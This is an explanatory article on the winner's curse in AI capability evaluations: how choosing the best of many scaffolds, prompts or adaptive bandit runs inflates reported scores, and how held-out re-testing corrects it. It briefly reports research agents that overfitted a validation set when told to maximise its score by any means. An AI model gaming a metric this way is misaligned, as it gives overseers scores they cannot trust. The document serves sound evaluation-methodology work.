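# Selection bias in AI capability scores chosen by adaptive search

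## What the best score from a search is meant to measure

Selection bias in AI capability scores is the gap between reported and real performance that arises when an evaluator tries many ways of running a model and reports the best result. Every score depends partly on luck, so the highest score tends to be one that benefited from good luck. Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. It matters most when a decision depends on the score, such as when a developer has promised stronger safeguards once a model's capabilities reach a dangerous level.

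Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a language model can break into computer systems in a test environment. The model only produces text on its own, so she runs it inside a scaffold (called a harness in some papers), a program that gives it tools, memory and control flow. She tries twenty scaffolds on fifty tasks. Their scores range from 36% to 60%, and she reports the 60%. That score could be an estimate of more than one quantity, and whether it is too high or too low depends on which one she wants to measure.

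The name "winner's curse" comes from the oil business. Capen, Clapp and Campbell (1971) described the problem in an article on competitive bidding for drilling leases. When several companies estimate how much oil lies under the same tract, the one with the most excessive estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner tends to overpay. Harrison and March (1984) described "postdecision surprises" in a setting without rivals, where one person picks the option with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this second phenomenon the optimizer's curse and proposed Bayesian adjustments for it. The evaluator with twenty scaffolds is also choosing without rivals, but AI researchers too have kept the older name.

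### Why evaluators search at all

She could avoid the problem by fixing one scaffold in advance and reporting whatever it scores, but a badly chosen scaffold can hide most of what a model can do. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects cases from HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, in which the same model was tested under two scaffolds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% under one and 34% under the other, and GPT-5 Medium scored 46% and 12%. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques multiplied a model's performance by up to twenty. An attacker who steals a model, or simply has months to experiment with it, will keep trying scaffolds after finding one that runs. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the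 UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), justifies elicitation work on the grounds that without it, evaluators may significantly underestimate what skilled or malicious users could achieve.

Large gaps of this kind do not show that every search finds something, though. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through three widely used coding scaffolds and then, as a control, reran the same combinations with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold led consistently across models, but particular pairings had real effects. One scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points on one model and led a rival by 14 on another. An evaluator therefore has a reason to search, since nobody could have predicted which pairing would work, but most of the differences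 she sees between competently built scaffolds may be noise. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time.

A configuration is the full set of choices used to run a model, including its prompt, tools, scaffold, sampling settings and attempt budget. Elicitation is the effort to find a configuration that brings out what the model can do. A search is adaptive when earlier scores decide what the evaluator tries or repeats next. For example, she might see that the seventh scaffold did well, write three variants of it and drop the rest. Software can also do this automatically by proposing prompts, scoring them and refining the best. Picking the best of twenty scaffolds listed in advance is enough to cause selection bias, but adaptivity makes it harder to count the chances to get a high score by luck.

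The selection set is the group of tasks whose scores decide which configuration to keep. A held-out set consists of tasks of the same kind that were not used in the search. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, distinguishes between a "dev suite" and a test suite in the same way in its elicitation guidelines. In the running example, all fifty tasks are in the selection set, so none are held out. The winner is the configuration with the best score on the selection set. Its true success rate is the share it would solve of an unlimited number of tasks of the same kind. Inflation is the winner's score on the selection set minus its true success rate.

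### Two sources of luck

Suppose a scaffold has a true success rate of $p$ and the evaluator runs it once on each of $N$ independently drawn tasks. The standard error of its score, meaning the typical distance between score and truth, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

For a true rate of 50% and fifty tasks, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, so the scaffold will score between 36% and 64% about 95% of the time. The scores of twenty equally good scaffolds, each tested on its own fifty tasks, would vary about as much as those in the example.

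Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits this error into two parts. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks; another fifty, equally representative, might have been easier. Prediction noise comes from variation between runs, since the same model may succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. The two variances add up to the total variance. Running every task many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise, which shrinks only when the evaluator adds tasks. Data noise matters in danger evaluations because their tasks stand in for something wider. An evaluator could ignore it if only those fifty tasks mattered, as might be the case with a list of famous open problems.

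Prediction noise is larger than many people expect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations ten times each on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation.

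Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much each kind of luck contributes to the error. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation between runs of 1.5 points. The formula above gives a total standard error of 2.1 points for that rate on 500 tasks. Subtracting the variance between runs from the total variance leaves a standard error of about 1.5 points from the draw of tasks, so the two contributions were about equal in this case. On fifty tasks, each would be more than three times as large, nearly 5 points.

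When all twenty scaffolds face the same fifty tasks, a chance draw of easy tasks raises all twenty scores without favouring any scaffold. This is why Wang recommends comparing systems task by task on a shared set. Luck affects which scaffold wins only where it differs between scaffolds, through how their runs happened to go or an accidental fit between one scaffold and these particular tasks.

### Four quantities behind one number

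Write $\mu_c$ for the true success rate of configuration $c$, and $w$ for the winner. The reported 60% could stand for any of these:

- The winner's true success rate, $\mu_w$: how often the chosen scaffold would succeed on new tasks.
- The best available rate, $\max_c \mu_c$ over the twenty scaffolds she considered. The scaffold that has it may not be the one that won.
- The ceiling, which is the highest success rate the model could reach under any configuration at all, including ones nobody has thought of.
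- The procedure average, $\mathbb{E}[\mu_w]$: the mean result of repeating the whole search with fresh selection tasks and fresh runs, and each time using whatever configuration it returns.

In an invented example, a search reports a score of 60% for its winning scaffold, whose true success rate is 48%. Another scaffold scored 50% through bad luck but has a true rate of 52%. Repeated searches would return scaffolds whose true rates average 49%, and a skilled team with another three months could build one that reaches 70%. The reported 60% is too high as an estimate of the 48%, 52% or 49% and too low as an estimate of the 70% ceiling. Much of the disagreement about whether evaluations overstate or understate capability comes from not saying which of these quantities a score is meant to estimate.

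*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) relates some of these gaps to one another. The paper is about randomised business experiments in which a firm tests several versions of something and deploys the one that scores best, but the same arithmetic applies here. Berman, Zhang and Zhao call the reported score minus the winner's true rate the selective winner's curse (inflation, here 12 points), and the reported score minus the best available rate the global winner's curse (8 points). The 4-point difference is the regret, which is what the firm loses by deploying the wrong version. This identity holds in every experiment. A method can therefore be good at finding the best option but poor at estimating how good it is. In their simulations, picking the version with the highest score did well on regret even where that score was a biased forecast.

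The procedure average is the least familiar of the four. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define it for automatic prompt search as

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}}, \hat a(B; D))\big],$$

where $D$ is the sample of tasks used in the search, $B$ the search budget, $\hat a$ the configuration the search returns and $W^{\text{new}}$ a fresh task. The average runs over the sample, the randomness inside the search and the new task. It suits someone who will tune again, for example a company that repeats its prompt search with every new model and wants to know what the habit is worth. Someone who has already settled on one scaffold and will keep it needs $\mu_w$ instead. If nobody searches, and the configuration is fixed before anyone sees a score, the two coincide.

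A danger threshold usually concerns something close to the best performance a model can reach. Shah and colleagues define capability thresholds as levels at which access to a model would significantly enhance an actor's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools, and what such an actor can do depends on the best configuration they can reach. But the best possible performance is not a usable standard because, as Shah and colleagues concede, there will always be some further way to improve a model's performance. They therefore aim for the capability accessible with roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would put in, and leave open how much effort an evaluator should make.

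A model's ceiling is meaningful only for a given budget and a given actor. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models with far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, than evaluations usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points on average. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, all six models were still improving at the cap of 10 million tokens. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure capability, treats a score as a function of spending and notes that a score "at the plateau" is undefined where the curve never flattens.

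No search directly measures even this bounded ceiling. The winner's true success rate is a lower bound on it, provided the actor could build or obtain the same scaffold and pay for the runs. The best available rate is a tighter lower bound. The reported score is neither of these bounds, because part of it is luck that does not carry over to a new target. How to decide about a threshold on such evidence is a separate problem.

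### Several attempts at each task

The winner's curse is easy to confuse with a different practice that also involves taking the best of several results. Many evaluations let a model attempt each task $k$ times and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The resulting figure is pass@k. To estimate it, an evaluator can run each task $m$ times, count the $s$ successes, and compute the chance that $k$ runs picked at random include at least one of them:

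$$1 - \binom{m-s}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

For a task solved in three runs out of ten, five attempts give a 92% chance. The score is the average over tasks.

Extra attempts can help a great deal. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' paper solved 34.4% of tasks in one attempt and 52.9% in five. If every task had been equally hard for it, five attempts would have solved 88%. The actual figure is lower because there are many tasks the agent almost never solves. Extra attempts are useful only to a user who can tell which one succeeded. Someone trying to break into a server usually can, because a successful attempt gives him access. For him, pass@5 measures a real ability that he can use again on a different server.

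Much of the gain from search depends on having a way to check answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly within one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, this added 25.2 points when the model was told after each submission whether it was right, and 9.3 points without this feedback. Even the smaller gain is generous, because a run counted as solved if any submission was correct, including one the model later abandoned. Counting only the first or last submission lowered solve rates on most benchmarks. METR cites an earlier, similar result that without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among many samples, such as majority vote, stop improving after several hundred samples.

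Choosing the best configuration differs from pass@k, in which a user takes the best of several attempts at each new task. If all twenty scaffolds have a true success rate of 40%, luck can still put one above 50% on fifty tasks, and the evaluator will report that one. A user who adopts it can expect to solve only 40% of new tasks, however carefully they check the answers, because the evaluator chose it for its average on the original fifty.

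An evaluation can combine pass@k with selection among configurations. If the evaluator counts a task as solved whenever any of the twenty scaffolds solved it, she has measured something like pass@20 with varied attempts, and a user who can run all twenty and check the results could achieve that score. The attempt budget is part of the configuration, so a configuration with five attempts has a true pass@5 rate. If an evaluator compares twenty configurations by pass@5 and reports the highest score, that score still includes luck on the selection set.

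## Why the best score is too high, and by how much

Suppose now that all twenty of the evaluator's scaffolds have a true success rate of 30%. Each scaffold has about an 8% chance of solving at least twenty of the fifty tasks, for a score of 40% or more. If the scaffolds' errors are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the twenty will score that high. She will therefore usually find a scaffold that seems to add at least ten points, even though the choice of scaffold has no effect on the true success rate.

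Berman and colleagues point out that taking a maximum is a convex operation, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. If each score is right on average, the expected best score is therefore at least the best available rate, which is at least the winner's true rate. This gives the direction of the error without assuming a bell curve or independent errors, but the size of the error does depend on such assumptions.

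### Equally good configurations

Let $K$ be the number of configurations, $p$ their common true success rate and $e$ the standard error of each score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, configuration $i$ scores $p + eZ_i$, where $Z_i$ is a draw from the standard normal distribution. The best score is $p + e\max_i Z_i$, so the expected inflation is

$$e\,\kappa_K, \qquad \kappa_K = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)\big].$$

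To find $\kappa_K$, note that all $K$ draws fall below a value $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^K$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over it gives

$$\kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. A computer evaluates this integral easily. The result is 0.56 for two configurations, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

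In the example, $e = \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/50}$, or 6.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.87 gives an inflation of 12 points and an expected best score of about 42%. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 42.4%, so the normal approximation works well here.

The same constant also gives the expected gap between the top and bottom scores. By symmetry, this gap is twice the expected distance from the mean to the top score. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap for normal samples. For twenty equally good scaffolds with a true rate of 48%, it is 26 points, slightly more than the 24 points in the opening example.

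Inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, because $e$ is. With 200 tasks instead of 50 it drops from 12 points to 6, and with 800 tasks to 3. It grows much more slowly with the number of configurations. Going from twenty to a hundred raises it from 12 points to 16, and testing everything on 90 tasks instead of 50 would cancel the increase. The growth is slow because the tail of the normal distribution thins so quickly that each further increase in the expected maximum takes many more draws. For very large $K$, $\kappa_K$ approaches $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, but this popular approximation is inaccurate at realistic values of $K$. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, note that it gives 1.67 for four candidates instead of the correct 1.03. Even for a hundred it gives 3.03 instead of 2.51.

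The approximation breaks down near 0% and 100%. Suppose twenty scaffolds each have a true rate of 98%. On fifty tasks, at least one of them will almost certainly get everything right, so the inflation is 2 points. The formula predicts 3.7 points, which would put the best score above 100%. At a true rate of 2%, the formula predicts too little inflation. It gives a best score of 5.7%, but the exact figure is 6.4% because the distribution of successes has a long upper tail. The inflation is only a few points, but it makes the best score more than three times the true rate. This matters on hard tasks, where an evaluator may read any success as a sign of a new ability. If the true rate is exactly zero, there is no inflation, because no scaffold ever succeeds.

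### Configurations that differ

Real scaffolds are rarely all equally good. Suppose their true rates vary around an average $m$ with standard deviation $s$, the spread, and that each score adds an independent error of standard error $e$. The scores then have variance $s^2 + e^2$. The share of this variance that comes from true differences is the reliability ratio,

$$r = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

When both the true rates and the errors are normal, $r$ also tells the evaluator how to predict a true rate from a score. The covariance between the two is $s^2$, and dividing by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the prediction line:

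$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid x_i] = m + r\,(x_i - m),$$

where $x_i$ is the score of configuration $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true rate. A scaffold that scores 10 points above average is truly above average by $10r$ points, on average.

This applies to the winner too. Once the evaluator knows $m$, $s$ and $e$, the other scaffolds' scores tell her nothing more about the winner's true rate, so the fact that it came first adds nothing to what its score already told her. The winner keeps a share $r$ of its apparent lead and loses the rest. Its expected lead over the average is $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, so the expected inflation is

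$$(1-r)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2} = \frac{\kappa_K\,e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

Hu and Tang prove a version of this for systems that rewrite their own instructions, and identify it with the breeder's equation from genetics. When a breeder mates only the heaviest animals, the offspring keep just the heritable share of their parents' extra weight. Shrinkage uses the same ratio to correct scores when no fresh tasks are left.

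For twenty scaffolds that average 30% on fifty tasks, the formulas give these values (in percent, with spread and inflation in points):

| Spread $s$ | Reliability $r$ | Expected best score | Winner's true rate | Best available rate | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 42.1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 43.3 | 32.4 | 35.6 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 52.3 | 45.7 | 48.7 | 6.6 |

With a spread of 3 points, the winner's reported gain over the average scaffold is 13 points, but its true gain is only a little over 2. The reported gain rises to 22 points when the spread is 10, and 16 of those points are real. The highest reported score in the table has the least inflation, so a high score is not evidence of a large winner's curse. The evaluator needs to know how much scaffolds of this kind usually differ. In the last two rows, the winner's true rate is about 3 points below the best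 available rate because luck sometimes puts the wrong scaffold first.

True differences between configurations also make the inflation shrink faster with extra tasks than it would under the square-root rule, which applies when configurations are tied or nearly so. With a spread of 3 points, the inflation falls from 11 points with 50 tasks to 4.4 with 200 and 1.4 with 800.

The chosen option's estimate can tend to be too high even when the choice is nearly always right. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment from picking the best of three options whose true values are a fixed distance apart. Measured in standard errors, it is 0.85 when the options are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard error apart and 0.07 when they are three apart. At a separation of two, the decision-maker picks the best option 92% of the time but still expects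 a disappointment of 0.21. The original article gave 0.05 for that case because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly as the options move apart than that article suggested.

The reliability ratio $s$ depends on the assumption that true rates follow a bell curve. If two of twenty scaffolds crash on most tasks, they widen the spread without making the winner's lead more trustworthy. An evaluator who computes $s$ from all twenty will then trust the winner's score too much. Hu and Tang found this problem in their own data, where occasional disastrous rewrites made the normal formula overstate reliability.

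### What shared tasks change

So far each scaffold has had independent errors. When all of them face the same fifty tasks, write the error of configuration $i$ as $C + \eta_i$, where $C$ is the common luck of the task draw and $\eta_i$ is the configuration's own luck. If $\rho$ is the share of the error variance that comes from $C$, then $\rho$ is also the correlation between any two configurations' errors. Since $C$ favours no scaffold and averages zero over repeated draws of tasks, only the individual parts inflate the winner's score, by

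$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e\,\kappa_K.$$

For one agent in the data of Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, the task draw and run-to-run luck contributed about equally to the error. If twenty equally good scaffolds resembled that agent and all found exactly the same tasks hard, $\rho$ would be about one half. The inflation in the running example would then fall from 12.1 points to 8.6, about the same as for six or seven independent scaffolds. If the scaffolds differ in quality, the evaluator replaces $e^2$ with $(1-\rho)e^2$ in the reliability ratio. With a spread of 3 points, the ratio rises from 0.18 to 0.30 and the inflation falls from 11 points to 7.

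The winner's score still includes the common luck, though. When $\rho$ is one half, that luck has a standard error of 4.6 points, which makes the result uncertain but doesn't bias it in either direction.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for leaderboards that allows any pattern of correlation between entries on the same task. For entries exactly tied at the top, the winner's bias is $\delta/\sqrt{N}$ plus terms that shrink faster, where $N$ is the number of tasks and $\delta$ is the expected maximum of normal variables with the same covariances as the entries' task scores. Keeping the bias below $\varepsilon$ therefore takes about $(\delta/\varepsilon)^2$ tasks. For the twenty scaffolds at 30% with independent errors, $\delta$ is 0.86, so it takes about 290 tasks to keep the bias under 5 points and 7,300 to keep it under 1 point. Exact ties are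 an idealisation, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, but they approximate a group of configurations too close for the test to separate.

Correlations between scores can be high in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes were independent. The paper also proves that such similarity tightens the bounds on how far any score can stray from its true value. Prompts for language models can be even more alike. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), pools of more than a hundred prompts inflated the best score only as much as 1.5 to 3.5 independent prompts would. Counting every prompt as a separate draw can therefore badly overstate the inflation.

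### Writing new candidates after seeing failures

All of these formulas assume that the evaluator listed her configurations before seeing any scores. Suppose instead that she reads the transcripts of failed tasks, finds that the model kept misusing one tool, and adds a paragraph of instructions about it. The instructions may be a real improvement, or they may fix three tasks in the selection set but rarely matter elsewhere, in which case the score rises by 6 points and the true rate hardly moves. The inflation then comes from fitting the tasks as well as from luck in the runs. Running each task many times and averaging would not reveal the difference, because the new instructions do help on those three tasks.

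A cruder mistake is to test a change only on the tasks that failed. If a scaffold has a 30% chance of success on every task and a researcher reruns the failures with an edit that does nothing, about 30% of them will succeed the second time. Adding these to the earlier successes raises the score from about 30% to about 51%. The researcher then credits the edit with a gain that came from giving the failed tasks a second attempt.

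In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) summarise how much adaptive reuse of a test set can increase error. If $K$ candidates are fixed in advance and scored on $N$ test items, the largest error is of order $\sqrt{\log K/N}$. If candidates are chosen using earlier scores, it can reach order $\sqrt{K/N}$, and known strategies achieve this.

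If someone answers 1,000 yes/no questions by flipping coins, and does this 100 times, the best of the 100 answer sheets will score about 54%. Suppose they then reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below half, so that all the sheets are slightly better than chance on these questions, and take a majority vote on each question. The combined sheet will score about 60%, although its true success rate on new questions is still 50%. Only the combined sheet is adaptive, because the first 100 did not depend on any score. An evaluator who merges the features of her highest-scoring prompts is doing something similar but milder.

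The general guarantees are weak at the scale of a typical agent evaluation. For twenty configurations fixed in advance and tested on fifty tasks, a standard bound gives 95% confidence that no score is off by more than 26 points. To cover adaptive choice, Mania and colleagues count every configuration the evaluator might have tried. A score on fifty tasks can take 51 values, so each round multiplies the number of configurations the evaluator might try next by 51. Over twenty such rounds, the same bound allows an error of up to 89 points. If the evaluator sees which tasks passed and failed, instead of just the total, the bound is already 62 points after one round. These figures are worst cases, so they don't predict severe inflation, but they mean that theory cannot rule it out.

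Ordinary practice usually causes much less overfitting than the worst case. Feldman and colleagues tried to overfit ImageNet, a test of labelling 50,000 photographs, as much as they could. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, and they doubt that a well-intentioned researcher would happen upon a similar method. One reason is that a score reveals less about the right answers when there are a thousand possible labels than when there are two. Another possible reason is that a short configuration can hold only a limited amount of information about the selection set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, use description length to derive a formal guarantee against overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) applies the idea to AI research agents by requiring their findings to fit in a short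 prompt. The protection has limits, since the same agents overfitted reliably when told to maximise the validation score by any means.

Many automatic searches propose a change, score it against the current version and keep it if the score goes up. This keep-if-better rule inflates scores even with one candidate per round. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes the system worse by one standard error of the measured difference. Before selection, the measurement is right on average. But the search keeps the change only when the error in its favour is larger than the harm, and among kept changes that error averages 1.53 standard errors. On average, a kept change therefore looks like a gain of about half a standard error when it is a loss of one. Hu and Tang also prove that if every proposal is equally harmful and the search draws fresh tasks each round, true performance drifts downwards while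 every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

Most searches reuse the same tasks, a case the proofs do not cover. The current version was selected partly by luck on these tasks, so a new candidate must beat a score that is already too high. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It could lead the search to accept fewer changes, possibly rejecting real improvements, but they present it as a possible mechanism and did not isolate its effect. They measured a combined inflation of 13 to 20 points in loops that reused 16 items. No formula yet predicts this inflation for a search that writes its own candidates. Putting the number of candidates into $e\,\kappa_K$ gives a rough estimate, which can be too high when the candidates are near-copies and too low when the search fits its changes to particular tasks.

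### Dropping unlucky configurations early

Testing twenty scaffolds in full is expensive, so an evaluator might run each on a few tasks and then test only the promising ones further. Multi-armed bandit algorithms, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines, automate this. Each configuration is an "arm", and the algorithm pulls an arm by running that configuration on another task. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) describes using these algorithms to choose between models, prompts and settings on a limited budget.

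Surprisingly, giving more runs to configurations that score well early biases each configuration's average score downward. Nie, Tian and colleagues prove this for a broad class of bandit algorithms in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). Further runs bring a lucky configuration's average back towards its true value, but an unlucky one keeps its low average because it gets no more runs.

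Their smallest example can be worked out exactly. Two scaffolds, A and B, each truly solve 30% of tasks. Each gets one task, and a third task goes to whichever did better, or to A if they tied. Over many repetitions, A's score averages 26.9% and B's averages 22.7%, both below the true 30%. But the higher of the two final scores, which is the one reported, averages 43.7%, far above it. This can happen because the reported score comes from A in some repetitions and B in others, usually whichever was lucky.

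An evaluator's search therefore overstates the winning scaffold's ability and understates the ability of those she abandoned. A scaffold with a true success rate of 40% solves two or fewer of its first ten tasks 17% of the time. If she drops it at that point, the best scaffold available may be one she recorded at 20% or lower.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula for the bias of a fixed configuration $k$. Let $\hat\mu_k$ be its average score and $n_k$ the number of runs it ends up with. Every run succeeds with probability $\mu_k$, however the algorithm decided to make it, so the expected number of successes is $\mu_k\,\mathbb{E}[n_k]$. The number of successes is also $\hat\mu_k n_k$. Equating the two expectations and rearranging gives

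$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\mu_k] - \mu_k = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu_k,\, n_k)}{\mathbb{E}[n_k]}.$$

The bias is negative when high averages are correlated with more runs, as they are when an algorithm runs promising configurations more often, and positive when high averages are correlated with fewer runs.

### Stopping at a target

When an evaluator stops testing as soon as she likes the result, higher averages tend to come from fewer runs. Suppose she tests one scaffold with a true success rate of 30% until it first solves a task, and then reports its success rate over those runs. Shin and colleagues' formula for this case gives an average reported score of 52%. They also cite a 1968 theorem by Starr and Woodroofe, which shows that stopping when an average first crosses any upper boundary set in advance biases that average upwards, provided it is certain to cross eventually.

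A more realistic rule has the same problem. She plans to run the scaffold on fifty tasks, checks the score after every ten, and stops if it has reached 40%. She stops by the fortieth task 43% of the time, and the score she reports averages 35%, which is 5 points above the true 30% even though she tried only one scaffold. Suppose she instead runs every scaffold on all fifty tasks and keeps trying new ones until one reaches 40%. If all of them are truly at 30%, she will need about twelve attempts on average, and the score she reports will average 42%, the same as the best of twenty.

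*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a safer rule, which is to end an evaluation when the uncertainty interval around the score is narrow enough. This rule does not reward high scores as such. The paper also appeals to the Bayesian principle that an analyst who starts with a prior, meaning a probability distribution for the true rate before seeing data, draws the same conclusions from the same data whatever made her stop. This principle is compatible with the bias because the bias is an average over repeated evaluations of one scaffold with a fixed true rate, while the Bayesian guarantee is an average over all the true rates that the prior allows. The guarantee holds only if the prior is realistic.

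An adaptive search often favours promising configurations, stops on a good result and reports the leader. The first step biases average scores downward, and the other two bias them upward. Shin and colleagues show that the net bias can go either way, but prove that it is always upward for the configuration reported by lil'UCB, a well-known algorithm for finding the best arm. In their simulations, the inflation was larger when the arms' true scores were further apart, because the algorithm then stopped after fewer runs. With a fixed number of tasks, larger true differences instead reduce inflation. Whether other best-arm algorithms always inflate the winner's score was an open question when they wrote.

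A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), adds a fourth source of bias, "rewinding", in which the analyst looks back and reports the average at its peak. It also proves that the chosen configuration's average approaches its true rate as its number of runs grows without limit, whatever the rules for sampling and stopping.

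That last result assumes an unlimited supply of new, independent draws. An evaluator with fifty tasks quickly runs out of new ones, and repeating old tasks only averages out random variation between runs. The draws are also not independent across configurations. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that when models answer the same items, one model's result on the tenth item is correlated with another's. We can therefore use the bandit theorems to identify what biases scores in an adaptive evaluation, but not to predict how large the inflation will be on a small, shared set of tasks.

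## What re-testing on fresh tasks guarantees

The standard remedy for the winner's curse is to search on one set of tasks and test the winner on another. The evaluator freezes the winner's configuration, runs it once on tasks not used in the search, and reports the score whatever it is.

The proof that this works takes a few lines. Let $S$ stand for everything that happened in the search, including the selection tasks, the runs and her own decisions. The winner $w$ depends only on $S$. Let $Y_j$ be 1 if the winner solves held-out task $j$ and 0 if it fails, and let $\hat h$ be its average over $M$ held-out tasks. Knowing $S$ tells us which configuration won but nothing about the held-out tasks, because she drew them independently. Each is still a random draw, which $w$ solves with probability $\mu_w$. Therefore

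$$\mathbb{E}[\hat h \mid S] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}[Y_j \mid S] = \mu_w.$$

When a single configuration is re-tested on fresh tasks, an ordinary confidence interval for its score is valid without correction, no matter how many configurations the researcher tried or how adaptively she chose them.

A single unbiased score can still be far from the truth. If the winner solves 24 of 50 held-out tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 34% to 62%. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions of self-rewritten instructions on 64 unused items. This removed the average bias from the reported gains, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

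Averaging the equation over repeated searches shows that $\hat h$ is also unbiased for the procedure average, $\mathbb{E}[\mu_w]$. It underestimates the best available rate, $\max_c \mu_c$, on average, because $\mu_w$ can never exceed that rate and is below it whenever the search picks a worse configuration. In the earlier example of twenty scaffolds with a spread of 10 points, the winner's selection score is on average 3.6 points above the best available rate, and its held-out score is 3.0 points below it. Re-testing therefore replaces an overestimate with an underestimate of nearly the same size here.

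### New runs on the old tasks

Writing new tasks is expensive, and an evaluator may be tempted to rerun the winner on the tasks she already has. This removes only part of the inflation. Let $p_{c,i}$ be the chance that configuration $c$ solves task $i$ on a random run, a quantity that Zhang and colleagues also use to separate the task from the randomness of running it. Let $x_{c,i}$ be the share of $m$ actual runs that succeed. The error of the score $x_c$ on $N$ tasks is then

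$$x_c-\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_{c,i}-\mu_c) \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_{c,i}-p_{c,i}).$$

These sums are the two sources of luck described earlier. The first, the task part, has variance $\operatorname{Var}(p_{c,i})/N$. The second, the run part, has variance $\mathbb{E}[p_{c,i}(1-p_{c,i})]/(Nm)$, so only the run part shrinks as $m$ grows.

With a true rate of 30% and one run on each of fifty tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points. Suppose the choice of tasks and run-to-run variation contribute equally, at 4.6 points each. Ten runs per task reduce the run-to-run part to 1.4 points and the total to 4.8. A hundred runs per task reduce the total only to 4.6.

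The effect on the winner's score depends on how much of the task part the scaffolds share. Suppose half of its variance is common to all twenty, because the same tasks are easy for all of them, and half comes from accidental fit between each scaffold and these particular tasks. If the scaffolds are equally good, the winner's score is inflated by 10.5 points on average, 7 from lucky runs and 3.5 from accidental fit. Rerunning the winner on the same tasks removes the 7 points on average, but the other 3.5 remain however often she repeats the test. Testing it on new tasks removes all 10.5 on average.

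She could instead run every scaffold ten times per task during the search. That would lower the inflation to 6.6 points, but 5.5 of those would now come from accidental fit, because fit has more influence on which scaffold wins when there is less run luck. Using the same number of runs on 500 different tasks would lower the inflation to 3.3 points.

### Dividing a small pool of tasks

When no new tasks are available, the evaluator has to set some aside before she starts. More selection tasks help her choose a better configuration, and more held-out tasks make her report more precise. With 100 tasks and the same twenty scaffolds as before (average 30%, spread 10 points, independent errors), three possible divisions give:

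| Selection tasks | Held-out tasks | Winner's true rate (%) | Standard error of held-out score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 43.0 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 45.7 | 7.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 46.6 | 11.2 |

Moving from an even split to 80 selection tasks improves the winning scaffold's score by less than a point and makes the reported score much less precise. Using fewer selection tasks than an even split worsens the choice of scaffold by more than that, and adds less precision than the move to 80 loses. An even split is a reasonable compromise in this example, though how much precision she needs depends on how close the score is to the danger threshold.

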